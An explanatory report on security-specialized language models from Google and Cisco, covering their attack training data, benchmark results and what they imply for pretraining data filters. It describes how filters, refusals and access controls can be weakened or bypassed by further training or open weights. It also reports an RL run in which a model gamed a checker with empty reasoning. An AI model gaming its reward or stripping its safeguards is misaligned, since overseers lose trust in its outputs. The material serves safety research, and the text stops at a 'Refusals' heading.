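# Security-Specialized Language Models Trained on Added Attack Data, and What They Mean for Filtering

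## Security-specialized models, attack data and training-data filters

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, and what it can produce on a subject depends heavily on its training text. A security-specialized model is a language model that has been trained further on security material and does security work better than the original model, or refuses less of it. That work includes looking for flaws in source code, sorting alarms from a company's network, and penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weak points before attackers do. Security companies such as Trend Micro and AI laboratories such as OpenAI build models for this work.

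To make a security-specialized model, a developer gathers material about attacks, called attack data, and trains on it. Other developers search a general-purpose model's training text for documents on a hazardous subject and delete them before training, hoping the finished model will not know the subject. One developer could therefore delete a write-up of how intruders got into a hospital network while another trains on it. Both use similar tools. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security-specialized model whose developers filtered a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) to keep the security documents.

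Developers of security-specialized models add security data, but the main published experiments on removing training data concern other subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology text that bears on biological weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. These results apply to security only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in places.

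### How data enters a model

Training runs in stages, and a developer can add or withhold attack data at each of them. The first stage, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. The model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of general text by adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that make it up. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by industry standards. A model learns most of its facts during pretraining. Developers can also upsample chosen documents, repeating them so that they make up a larger share of the training data.

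Continued pretraining repeats the same exercise on a finished model, called the base model, using text from one field. It adds facts and vocabulary but can also overwrite old ones, so RedSage mixed in general educational text at a 30 percent ratio.

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests with good answers and mainly changes how the model responds. Some developers follow it with preference tuning, where each example is a pair of answers with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts and receives a reward for those that succeed. In security, the reward is often based on an automatic check, such as a test of whether an exploit worked. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow.

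*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) partly shows how much each training stage contributes. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter base model from the Qwen3 family on security material that another model had rewritten as textbook chapters, short questions and explanations, then instruction-tuned it on general and security examples. The resulting model averaged 62.4 on their security tests, against 48.6 for the standard Qwen3-8B. Preference tuning on general examples then left the score at 61.7, so the gain came from the security data rather than the preference tuning.

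Ovadia and colleagues also ran RL on three tasks with checkable answers, such as matching a known vulnerability to its category of weakness, starting once from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and once from their own model. Their model scored higher at every checkpoint and changed less during training. They interpret this as RL refining abilities that earlier training has partly developed. If that holds for harder tasks, a model never trained on text about a subject should also be a poor starting point for RL on it. But these were classification tasks, which are very different from breaking into a machine.

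*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) sorts existing security-specialized models into three training methods, which roughly follow the stages of training. One is large-scale continued pretraining, which Cisco used to make Foundation-Sec-8B by training Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Another is training on instruction and preference sets, which takes far less data. Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, for example, used 22,000 handcrafted questions and answers.

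The dominant recipe in 2025 and 2026 combines RL on checkable rewards with training on worked reasoning. PrivEsc-LLM shows that this can work with little data and a model of only 4 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a laptop. The model trained on 1,000 recorded sessions and then practised in generated Linux environments, where the task is to turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. It succeeded 95.8 percent of the time on 12 scenarios held back from training, within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading commercial model of early 2026. However, twelve scenarios of a single type are a small sample of what attackers do.

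Mayoral-Vilches objects that none of the three recipes captures what security staff do over a long job, including the commands that fail. He has a stake in this argument because his company, Alias Robotics, collects records of such work and supplies them to partners and selected customers.

### Descriptions, instructions and practice

"Attack data" covers very different kinds of material. One kind is descriptions of what attackers do. The standard collection of these is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the security field's term for how attackers operate. Its entry on phishing explains that intruders send deceptive messages to gain access to an organization's systems. The entry also lists ways to spot these messages, but it has too little detail for anyone to carry out an attack from it alone.

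Instructions give the steps of an attack. Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests, contains harmless examples, such as a command that lists the user accounts on a computer. Intruders often run such a command early on, so defenders run it on their own machines to see whether it sets off an alarm. Ovadia and colleagues took training material from both ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team.

Practice means working in an environment where the model can try something and find out whether it worked. For example, the model might try to decode a message in a deliberately weak cipher, and a program compares its answer with the original text. Mayoral-Vilches cites a project that generated 5,000 cryptographic puzzles for RL. The share of contest problems of this type that Llama 3.1-8B solved at least once in eight tries rose from 0.35 to 0.88.

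The distinction matters for filtering because a filter removes documents, not practice environments. Deleting every cipher tutorial from the pretraining text would leave the puzzle generator unchanged. Documents can, however, be turned into practice material. In a project called Cyber-Zero, which Mayoral-Vilches also describes, developers had a language model turn written solutions to hacking contests into imitation practice sessions and trained on those, with no live environment. A filter that caught the written solutions would remove some of the raw material for practice, but only from the model whose text it cleaned.

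### Knowledge, skill and willingness

Further training can change what a model knows, what it can do with tools, and which requests it complies with. These can easily vary independently. A model may correctly explain what a memory error is but fail to write a working exploit for one, or it may be able to write the exploit but refuse to.

A pretraining filter acts directly only on knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering also works best on knowledge. They compared their results with earlier studies that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, where the filtered models sometimes resisted manipulation less well than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. The hypothesis fits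 the results so far, but nobody has tested it on security text, where much of the danger comes from skill rather than knowledge.

A model's security skills can improve without dedicated training data. In its release note *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic states that it deliberately avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but that the model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. Withholding practice on these tasks is different from removing text from the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4 percent of targets, compared with 38.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 80 percent for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work. However, Opus 5 took full control of the program on only 4 targets,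 compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4 percent of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4 percent.

The comparison cannot show whether the missing practice caused the gap in exploitation, because the two models differ in other respects, and the UK AI Security Institute found early versions of Opus 5 about level with Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. The results do show that the ability to find flaws comes with general coding ability, which no developer of a general-purpose model wants to filter out. Anthropic had also tried to limit security skills in an earlier release, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training.

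Willingness is the easiest of the three to change. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find and exploit flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Mayoral-Vilches notes that OpenAI described the first preview of the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly changing what the model would agree to do, rather than raising test scores uniformly.

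Training on security data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Mayoral-Vilches cites an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 54,928 synthetic security examples. The model's score for resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in its input) fell from 0.95 to 0.15. A developer who only meant to add knowledge could therefore make a model easier to misuse.

### How a data filter works

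A filter has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it starts with the check that takes the least computation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on their hazardous subject, then used a simple program to search every training document for those terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the collection, without further checks. The rest can go to a classifier, a small model that estimates from the whole text how likely a document is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled examples. The developer sets a threshold and discards every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous pages but also more harmless science. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the final language model. A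 developer can also skip the classifier and discard everything the keyword search catches. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the main body of their pretraining text, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents.

Security is a hard case for this procedure because defenders study the same material as attackers. Administrators read a security notice to learn which flaw to patch, and intruders can use it to learn where to look on unpatched machines. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes marking hazardous passages in the training text instead of deleting them, separates practical text on offensive operations from conceptual or defensive discussion. Its list of practical keywords includes "exploit", "backdoor" and "trojan", which are also common in antivirus bulletins. For biology, ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's general abilities, but for security the researchers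 had to add 4,173 documents from the field. Without them, the model tended to refuse innocent questions because harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind. Rathi and Radford removed single tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced the unwanted ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities. However, they worked with medicine, and even precise filtering doesn't help when defenders and attackers need the same sentence.

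Outsiders cannot easily check how commercial developers handle training-data filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the experiment it co-led, notes that some developers report filtering for safety but none describes the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect.

### Open weights and restricted access

A filter's usefulness depends on who holds the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a download of about 1.56 terabytes on July 27, 2026. Forkast noted that users who host it themselves bypass the safeguards on Moonshot's own service.

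Refusals trained into such a model do not last long either. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, further training undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Researchers are therefore interested in tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard survives before the removed ability returns. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures it by counting the tokens of further training that a model needs to predict text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does. Filtering appeals to developers of open-weight models because anyone who removes a filtered model's refusals must still supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

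Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights and admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some of the blocks on Opus 5 for approved researchers and companies. A developer can also make both a public and a restricted model from one training run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model's parameters, so the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep the complete one for trusted users.

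Restricted access does not suit everyone with a legitimate purpose. Mayoral-Vilches argues that much security work takes place on classified or isolated networks, where nobody can call a remote service, and that the people who do it need a specialized model on their own machines. Several developers meet this legitimate demand with security models that anyone can download. Filtering a general-purpose model's training data has no effect on what other developers train their models on. This raises the question of what removing attack data from a general-purpose model achieves if anyone can download a specialized model trained on added attack data.

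## Google's Sec-PaLM, SecLM and Sec-Gemini

In April 2023 Google announced Sec-PaLM, a version of its general-purpose language model PaLM fine-tuned, or trained further, for security. According to *Supercharging security with generative AI* (Potti, 2023), the training material came from what Google sees of attacks across its own services and from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and that Google had bought the year before. Mandiant's records covered vulnerabilities, malware, the habits of particular groups of attackers, and threat indicators, which are traces such as the address of a server that intruders use.

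Google sold access to Sec-PaLM through a platform called Security AI Workbench instead of offering the model for download. Partners such as Accenture could connect their own tools to the platform. The first product to use the model, VirusTotal Code Insight, explains in plain language what a suspicious script would do if run. Google planned others that would warn customers of a breach in progress, summarize threats, or turn a diagram of possible attack routes into readable text. A model needs to know a good deal about malicious code to do this work, but it doesn't have to write any. Potti's announcement included no test scores, so it does not show how much the fine-tuning improved on plain PaLM.

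### What goes into SecLM

Google's later security products run on SecLM, which is a platform rather than a single model. In a strategy document, Google Cloud describes it as a combination of several models, business logic and a system for looking things up. A list of its security material appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini in Google SecOps*, a help page for customers. Sorted by the three kinds of attack data, the list looks like this:

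| Material | What it contains | Kind of attack data |
|---|---|---|
| Security blogs and threat intelligence reports | Accounts of attacks and of the groups behind them | Descriptions |
| Vulnerability information | Records of known flaws | Descriptions |
| YARA and YARA-L detection rules | Patterns that identify a malicious file or a suspicious series of events in a log | Descriptions, in a form that software can check |
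| SOAR playbooks | Steps that a security team follows, partly automatically, after an alarm | Instructions, but for defence |
| Malware scripts | Code written to do harm | Instructions |
| Product documentation | Manuals for security products | None |

Most of this material describes attacks or helps defenders respond to them, but the malware scripts are a clear exception. A working script is more precise than a tutorial, so a filter aimed at attack instructions would have to catch it. None of the listed data is practice at carrying out attacks, although Google Cloud also mentions "other specialized datasets" without saying what they are.

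These early models fit the phrase "trained on upweighted attack data" only loosely. Sec-PaLM comes closest, because security material makes up a far larger share of a security fine-tuning set than of ordinary pretraining text. But Google has not said how many tokens it used, how it weighted attack material against the rest, whether it repeated any documents, or whether training for Sec-PaLM or the SecLM models included attempting exploits. It is also unclear whether SecLM was trained on its security sources at all. Google Cloud writes that SecLM "uses" them, which would also be true if the system only searched them when a customer asked a question.

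### Looking up threats instead of learning them

Engineers call this kind of search retrieval. When a customer asks about a newly reported flaw, the system uses the question to search a database and adds the matching records to the model's input alongside the question. The model then bases its answer on those records, a step known as grounding, and its parameters do not change.

Security news goes out of date within days, so training alone cannot keep a model current, but retrieval can. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's knowledge ends in March 2026, and on some subjects it may end as early as January 2025. With retrieval, the same model could answer a question about a flaw reported that morning. Google can also correct a record without retraining the model, and a customer's private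 files never have to enter the model's parameters. Customers of Security AI Workbench were already supplying their own data at the moment of use in 2023.

However, retrieval supplies facts rather than skill, and if the search misses the right record, the model can rely only on its training. Retrieval can also give a filtered model the text that its developer removed from its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology.

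Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental system, in April 2025. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, describe it as Gemini combined with security tools and near real-time knowledge. Their example is a question about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. Sec-Gemini recognized the name, which not every model did, and used Mandiant's records to describe the group. When asked about the vulnerabilities mentioned in that description, it added details from OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, and connected the vulnerabilities to the attackers who use them. Google offered the system free to selected organizations and professionals for research.

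Burzstein and Tishchenko report that Sec-Gemini beat other models on two parts of CTIBench, a public set of threat-intelligence tests. It led by at least 11 percent on CTI-MCQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, and by at least 10.5 percent on CTI-RCM, where the model reads the description of a vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it. *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products* (DrScott, 2025), a later post by a Google employee, compares these results with SecLM's. The comparison implies that Sec-Gemini scored about 86 percent on both tests and its nearest rivals about 75, so the leads are in percentage points.

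Burzstein and Tishchenko credit Sec-Gemini's lead to its integration of Google Threat Intelligence, OSV and other sources. DrScott similarly credits better retrieval and specialized grounding data for SecLM's scores, which by June 2025 had reached 88.5 percent on the multiple-choice test and 84.6 percent on the other. Google does not claim that Sec-Gemini's lead comes from training on attack data, though training may have contributed. According to DevX, a Google research lead said the company continuously trains Sec-Gemini on carefully selected data. To separate the effect of training from that of the connected sources, Google would have to test the same model with its databases disconnected, and neither post reports such a test.

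In the weakness-naming test, a system that can look up public vulnerability records may be able to copy the answer, because those records often state the type of weakness. Google does not say whether it guarded against this, or whether the rival models could search at all. Both tests measure knowledge and do not require a model to find a new flaw, exploit one or repair one.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and 3.8 Flash Cyber

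Google's next specialized models work on code. Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber from the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash to find flaws, confirm they are real and write the fixes (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). To choose good examples, Google draws on more than 700,000 vulnerability records in OSV and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to see what makes them crash.

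Popa and Flynn write that Google's models learn to operate professional tools, read through millions of lines of code and work on a security task for hours. This is as close as Google comes to describing training by practice. Recorded crashes would suit practice with automatic checks, but Google does not say whether it trained the model this way or whether it ever rewarded a working exploit.

The effect of the added training is easier to see here than with Sec-Gemini, because Google compared Flash Cyber with its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both searched V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with the same fixed number of runs. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber found ten issues that both other models missed. The fine-tuning therefore helped, but on this test the base model found 85 percent as many issues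 without it. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* points out that Google has published no false-positive rates, no figures on how many patches programmers accepted, and no independent tests in production.

A model trained to find and repair flaws can also exploit them. In two hours of work for one of Google's security teams, 3.5 Flash Cyber found flaws that would let an outsider run commands on Google's systems, along with a memory error in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections, one that shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory and one that stops a program from running code from memory it can write to. Popa and Flynn present this as a success for defence, since Google was testing its own systems, but an intruder could use the same skill. They do not say whether the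 ordinary 3.5 Flash could have done it.

In September 2026 Google released the next version as two models, one for everyone and one for defenders. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the two share a core, and "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity" helped improve that core's coding and reasoning, so the public model received the security training too. Anthropic, by contrast, avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If Google is right that such training improves coding in general, a developer who withholds it also gives up some coding ability. But Google has published no comparison with a model trained without it, so the size of that loss is unknown.

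Google says the two models differ mainly in their safeguards. The Cyber version refuses less security work, which is Google's stated reason for restricting it. Google also says it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them, and most of its published results concern finding and fixing flaws. On CWE-Bench, a patching test run by an outside company, Collinear, 3.8 Flash Cyber fixed 47.2 percent of flaws at the first attempt, against 47.8 percent for a leading model that costs much more to run. The other two results come from Google's own tests. On an internal test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages, the model succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, and Chrome's security team counted 2.6 times as many correct patches from it as from the best commercial models.

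Google DeepMind's safety assessment of the public 3.8 Flash is slightly at odds with this, because it found no material increase over version 3.7 in the areas that Google's safety framework covers, including cyber offence. Both statements can be true, since the framework concerns the ability to cause severe harm and Google says it emphasized repair. But 3.5 Flash Cyber wrote an exploit, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction between repair and the ability to cause harm.

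Google admits users to its cyber models through the Fairwind Program, which is similar to OpenAI's access tiers. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's background and security history, and gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Members may simulate attacks with authorization, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, provided the work is for defence or academic research. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they may not share or resell access. Google argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that defenders otherwise have to choose between huge, expensive models and small open-weight ones that may struggle with complicated repairs, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so.

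### Argon and its successors

On September 30, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model for coding, office work and cyber defence, in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google told the press it had trained Argon to be highly capable at defence. Fairwind members were the first outsiders to receive it. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that they and Google's own teams got a version without cyber guardrails, while Google kept adjusting the guardrails for everybody else. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) noted that Google gave no date for a public release. The head start lasted 13 days, until October 13, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, opened the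 model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers.

Argon had by then overtaken the specialized model, 3.8 Flash Cyber. Wiz, Google's cloud security business, had both models probe live web systems without seeing the source code. Argon was better at mapping the systems, finding their flaws and producing evidence that an attack would work. Argon is larger than Google's earlier Pro models, and Google has not said how much of the improvement came from size and how much from security training.

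Google also gave defenders first access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which dates from late October. It scored 88.2 percent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, 71.0 percent on one of fixing them, and 54.8 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if a flaw is exploitable. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) adds that these tests ran without guardrails, so the scores show what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

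With Gemini 4 Neon, Google went back to pairing a general model with a security model. Developers and paying subscribers got the general model immediately, and Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* reports that "Neon for cyber" would go to Fairwind members within days. Google has not released the parameters of any of these models, so outsiders cannot train a copy of the base model on security data and measure the effect of that training.

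## Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B

Cisco has published much more about its security models than Google has. In April 2025 its Foundation AI team released Foundation-Sec-8B, an open-weight model made by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2025) describes how the team collected that text and compares the model with Llama 3.1-8B on the same tests. Cisco later released a chat version and one that reasons step by step.

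### Collecting the text

Continued pretraining in other fields often uses tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but earlier security models had used fewer than 2 billion. Security takes up a small part of the web, so Kassianik and colleagues gathered text in two ways. They wrote custom programs to copy pages from sources they already knew to be good, and they ran a general crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and follows its links to new ones. To keep the crawl on topic, they had it follow links only from pages about security.

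The crawl collected more than 4 tebibytes of raw data. After converting the files to plain text, the team first filtered for security content with a list of about 800 terms and acronyms, counting any page that contained at least one as relevant. This caught most security pages but also a great many unrelated ones. Cisco had the same problem when searching other data with a list of 795 keywords. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to 17 keywords that have other common meanings, such as "sandbox" and "policy".

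The team therefore trained a small classifier. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled the 26,000 example documents, half of them about security and half not. On documents held back from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines precision (P), the share of accepted pages that really are about security, with recall (R), the share of security pages that the classifier accepts:

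F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A classifier that made no mistakes of either kind would score 1.

O'Brien and colleagues used a similar procedure on biology text, except that they deleted what their filter caught and Cisco kept it. Mistakes matter less to Cisco, because if its classifier misses a page about an exploit, the model has one fewer example to learn from, whereas if a removal filter misses that page, the model trains on hazardous text. Cisco's classification task was also easier, because it only required separating security from other subjects, not attack instructions from defensive advice.

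The team also removed repeated paragraphs and replaced personal information. Just under 25 gibibytes (GiB) of text remained, about 0.6 percent of the original volume. This percentage overstates how strict the filters were, because much of a raw web page is layout code, but the filters did discard about 90 percent of the files.

Finally, the team upsampled text on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). This gave 5.1 billion tokens, of which 99 percent went into training. Unlike Google, Cisco says outright that it gave extra weight to descriptions of attacks, but Kassianik and colleagues do not give the upsampling factor. They also did not train a second model without upsampling, so the effect of the repetition is unknown. The 5.1 billion tokens include the repeats, so the amount of distinct text must be somewhat smaller. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*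 (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 billion tokens for the same model and does not explain the difference.

All of the training text came from public websites, and the training included no hands-on practice. The model's download page, Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), lists threat intelligence reports, vulnerability databases, security standards and documents on responding to break-ins. Most of this is descriptive. The crawl probably picked up attack instructions too, since the classifier accepted anything about security, but Cisco gives no breakdown.

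### Security text that ordinary filters discard

Kassianik and colleagues ran their own crawl instead of searching FineWeb, a huge public collection of web text that the company Hugging Face had already cleaned. They decided against FineWeb because it includes a page only if a language-detection program gives it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. Security text often scores lower because it is full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences.

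One of the paper's examples is a record of a flaw in MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. One sentence explains which versions have the flaw and what an attacker can do with it, and the rest is mostly package names, version numbers and web addresses. The record falls below the threshold, even though anyone who runs a MediaWiki site would want to read it.

Another example failed a different filter, which judges writing quality. It is a MITRE ATT&CK entry on how intruders search the memory of running Linux programs for passwords. The entry includes a search command that carries out part of the attack, so it is closer to instructions than the catalogue's entry on phishing. It also names a monitoring tool that defenders can use to spot the intrusion.

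The team then tested several filters on 1,000 documents drawn at random from its own data. It had a leading language model judge whether each document was well written and about security, and checked which ones the filters would have kept. The filters rejected some pages from ATT&CK and from the public list of known vulnerabilities, so the team dropped most of its rule-based quality filters.

A developer who cleans web text in the usual way therefore removes some security text unintentionally. Kassianik and colleagues give examples but no count, so the size of the loss is unknown. It can't be total, because RedSage's developers later found enough security text in a ready-made web collection to train on. Ordinary cleaning is also a poor substitute for a safety filter, because it removes text for odd formatting rather than danger. It may discard a terse vulnerability record and keep a fluent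 tutorial on exploiting the same flaw. It also complicates experiments on deliberate filtering, because the "unfiltered" model's training data may already be missing some of the text in question.

### What the tests ask

Kassianik and colleagues used three sets of security questions. One of them, CTIBench, covers threat intelligence, and Google also used it for Sec-Gemini. Its multiple-choice part (CTIBench-MCQA) has 2,500 questions on subjects such as ATT&CK, security standards and European data-protection law. In its root-cause mapping part (CTIBench-RCM), the model matches a description of a flaw to a number in a public catalogue of weaknesses. One item describes an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, in a program called Novel-Plus. The correct answer is CWE-89. That description already names SQL injection, so the model only has to know its number,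 but other items require more inference.

CyberMetric consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote from standards, research papers and books. Human experts spent more than 200 hours checking questions, but the larger versions still contain unchecked ones, so Cisco used the 500-question version. SecBench tests both memory and logical reasoning, and many of its questions come from a question-writing contest for security experts. Cisco used its roughly 600 English multiple-choice questions.

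To see whether the model had forgotten other things, the team added MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Both models saw five worked examples before each question, because a base model only continues text and can't reliably follow instructions. The scores are averages over ten runs, where 1 would mean that every answer was correct:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
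|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.623 | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 0.630 | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| CyberMetric | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.918 |
| SecBench | 0.735 | 0.723 | 0.832 |
| MMLU | 0.617 | 0.593 | not reported |

The added text clearly helped with root-cause mapping, where the model gained 9 percentage points and slightly outscored a Llama model almost nine times its size. It gained about 4 points on the CTIBench questions and nothing on CyberMetric. The small drop on SecBench is about as large as the variation between runs, but the 2.4-point drop on MMLU is much larger. Cisco advertises gains of 3 to 9 points "across security-specific benchmarks" on the download page, but only the two CTIBench tests showed such gains. WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B, a Llama-based model for penetration testers, scored within a point of Llama 3.1-8B on all four security tests.

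The gains probably came where the training text was most like the test. CTIBench draws on ATT&CK and public vulnerability records, and Cisco collected both kinds of material and upsampled descriptions of attackers' methods. CyberMetric and SecBench cover security more broadly, and the larger, general-purpose Llama model beat Foundation-Sec-8B on them by 7 and 11 points, even though Foundation-Sec-8B had been trained on 5.1 billion extra tokens of security text.

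Some of the gain on root-cause mapping could also come from memorized answers in public vulnerability records, since Kassianik and colleagues do not describe checking their training text for test items. Weerawardhena and colleagues found such contamination elsewhere, with 83 percent of the root-cause items appearing word for word in Primus-Reasoning, a public security training set that its makers openly built from CTIBench tasks.

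These tests measure recall and classification, as the team intended. None requires a model to write an exploit, run a tool or break into anything. The team left out CyberSecEval 3, a suite that covers spear phishing and autonomous attacks, saying that it does not assess knowledge. Kassianik and colleagues also write that they did not design the model for coding, and they list coding and tool use as future work. Their results therefore cannot show whether training on 5.1 billion tokens about security made the model better at attacking.

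### The Instruct and Reasoning versions

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct (August 2025) is a chat version of the base model. Weerawardhena and colleagues used instruction tuning and then preference tuning, mostly on synthetic examples. They wanted the model's security knowledge to come from continued pretraining and tried not to teach it new security facts during fine-tuning, because earlier research had found that models that learn new facts at that stage make more things up.

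While choosing their data, Cisco's researchers estimated how many prompts in eight public, general-purpose instruction sets were about security. The shares ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, and one set, Tülu 3, contained about 13,000 such prompts. Many may be harmless, and the example they print from Tülu 3 asks for a program that stores passwords safely. But a developer who filtered only the pretraining text would leave all of these prompts in the instruction data.

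Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, released in January 2026, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues started again from the base model and trained it on about two million synthetic reasoning examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems.

They followed this with RL on security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The model wrote five answers to each question, and a program marked each one right or wrong. Because the program checked only the answer, the model at first gave correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, in some cases just the word "No". The team then added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The training rewarded correct answers to questions and gave no reward for working exploits.

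Yang and colleagues tested both versions against Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec Instruct | Foundation-Sec Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.607 | 0.650 | 0.691 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 0.531 | 0.704 | 0.753 |
| CTIBench-ATE (finding ATT&CK techniques in a report) | 0.132 | 0.358 | 0.491 |
| CWE-Prediction (root-cause mapping with newer records) | 0.473 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
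| CyberMetric, 2,000 questions | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.843 |
| SecBench | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.725 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.799 |

Both versions showed the same pattern as the base model, but more strongly. They did much better at threat intelligence and classification but not at broad security knowledge or programming. On root-cause mapping, the Reasoning model beat every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's far larger GPT-5, which scored 0.728. However, GPT-5 led on eight of the ten security tests that Yang and colleagues ran, including by 13 points on the CTIBench questions. The Reasoning model led on CWE-Prediction by only a fraction of a point.

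Results on CWE-Prediction partly address the concern that the model had memorized answers. Yang and colleagues built the test from 2025 vulnerability records and security advisories from 2024 and 2025, so that most of the material would be new to the model, and the gains persisted. Some of the advisories are older than April 10, 2025, when Cisco stopped collecting text, so the model may have seen them in training.

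The gaps in the table also depend on how the testers asked their questions and how the models formatted their answers. Llama's chat version scored 0.531 on root-cause mapping without worked examples, while the base model scored 0.630 with five. DeepHat, WhiteRabbitNeo's successor, dropped from 0.664 in one Cisco report to 0.434 in the next, largely because it did not put its answers on the last line.

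RL accounted for part of the improvement. It raised root-cause mapping from 69.5 to 75.3 percent and ATT&CK technique extraction from 39.4 to 49.1 percent, but it raised the CTIBench multiple-choice score by less than a point. This fits the view of Ovadia and colleagues that RL refines abilities that earlier training has partly developed.

### Refusals

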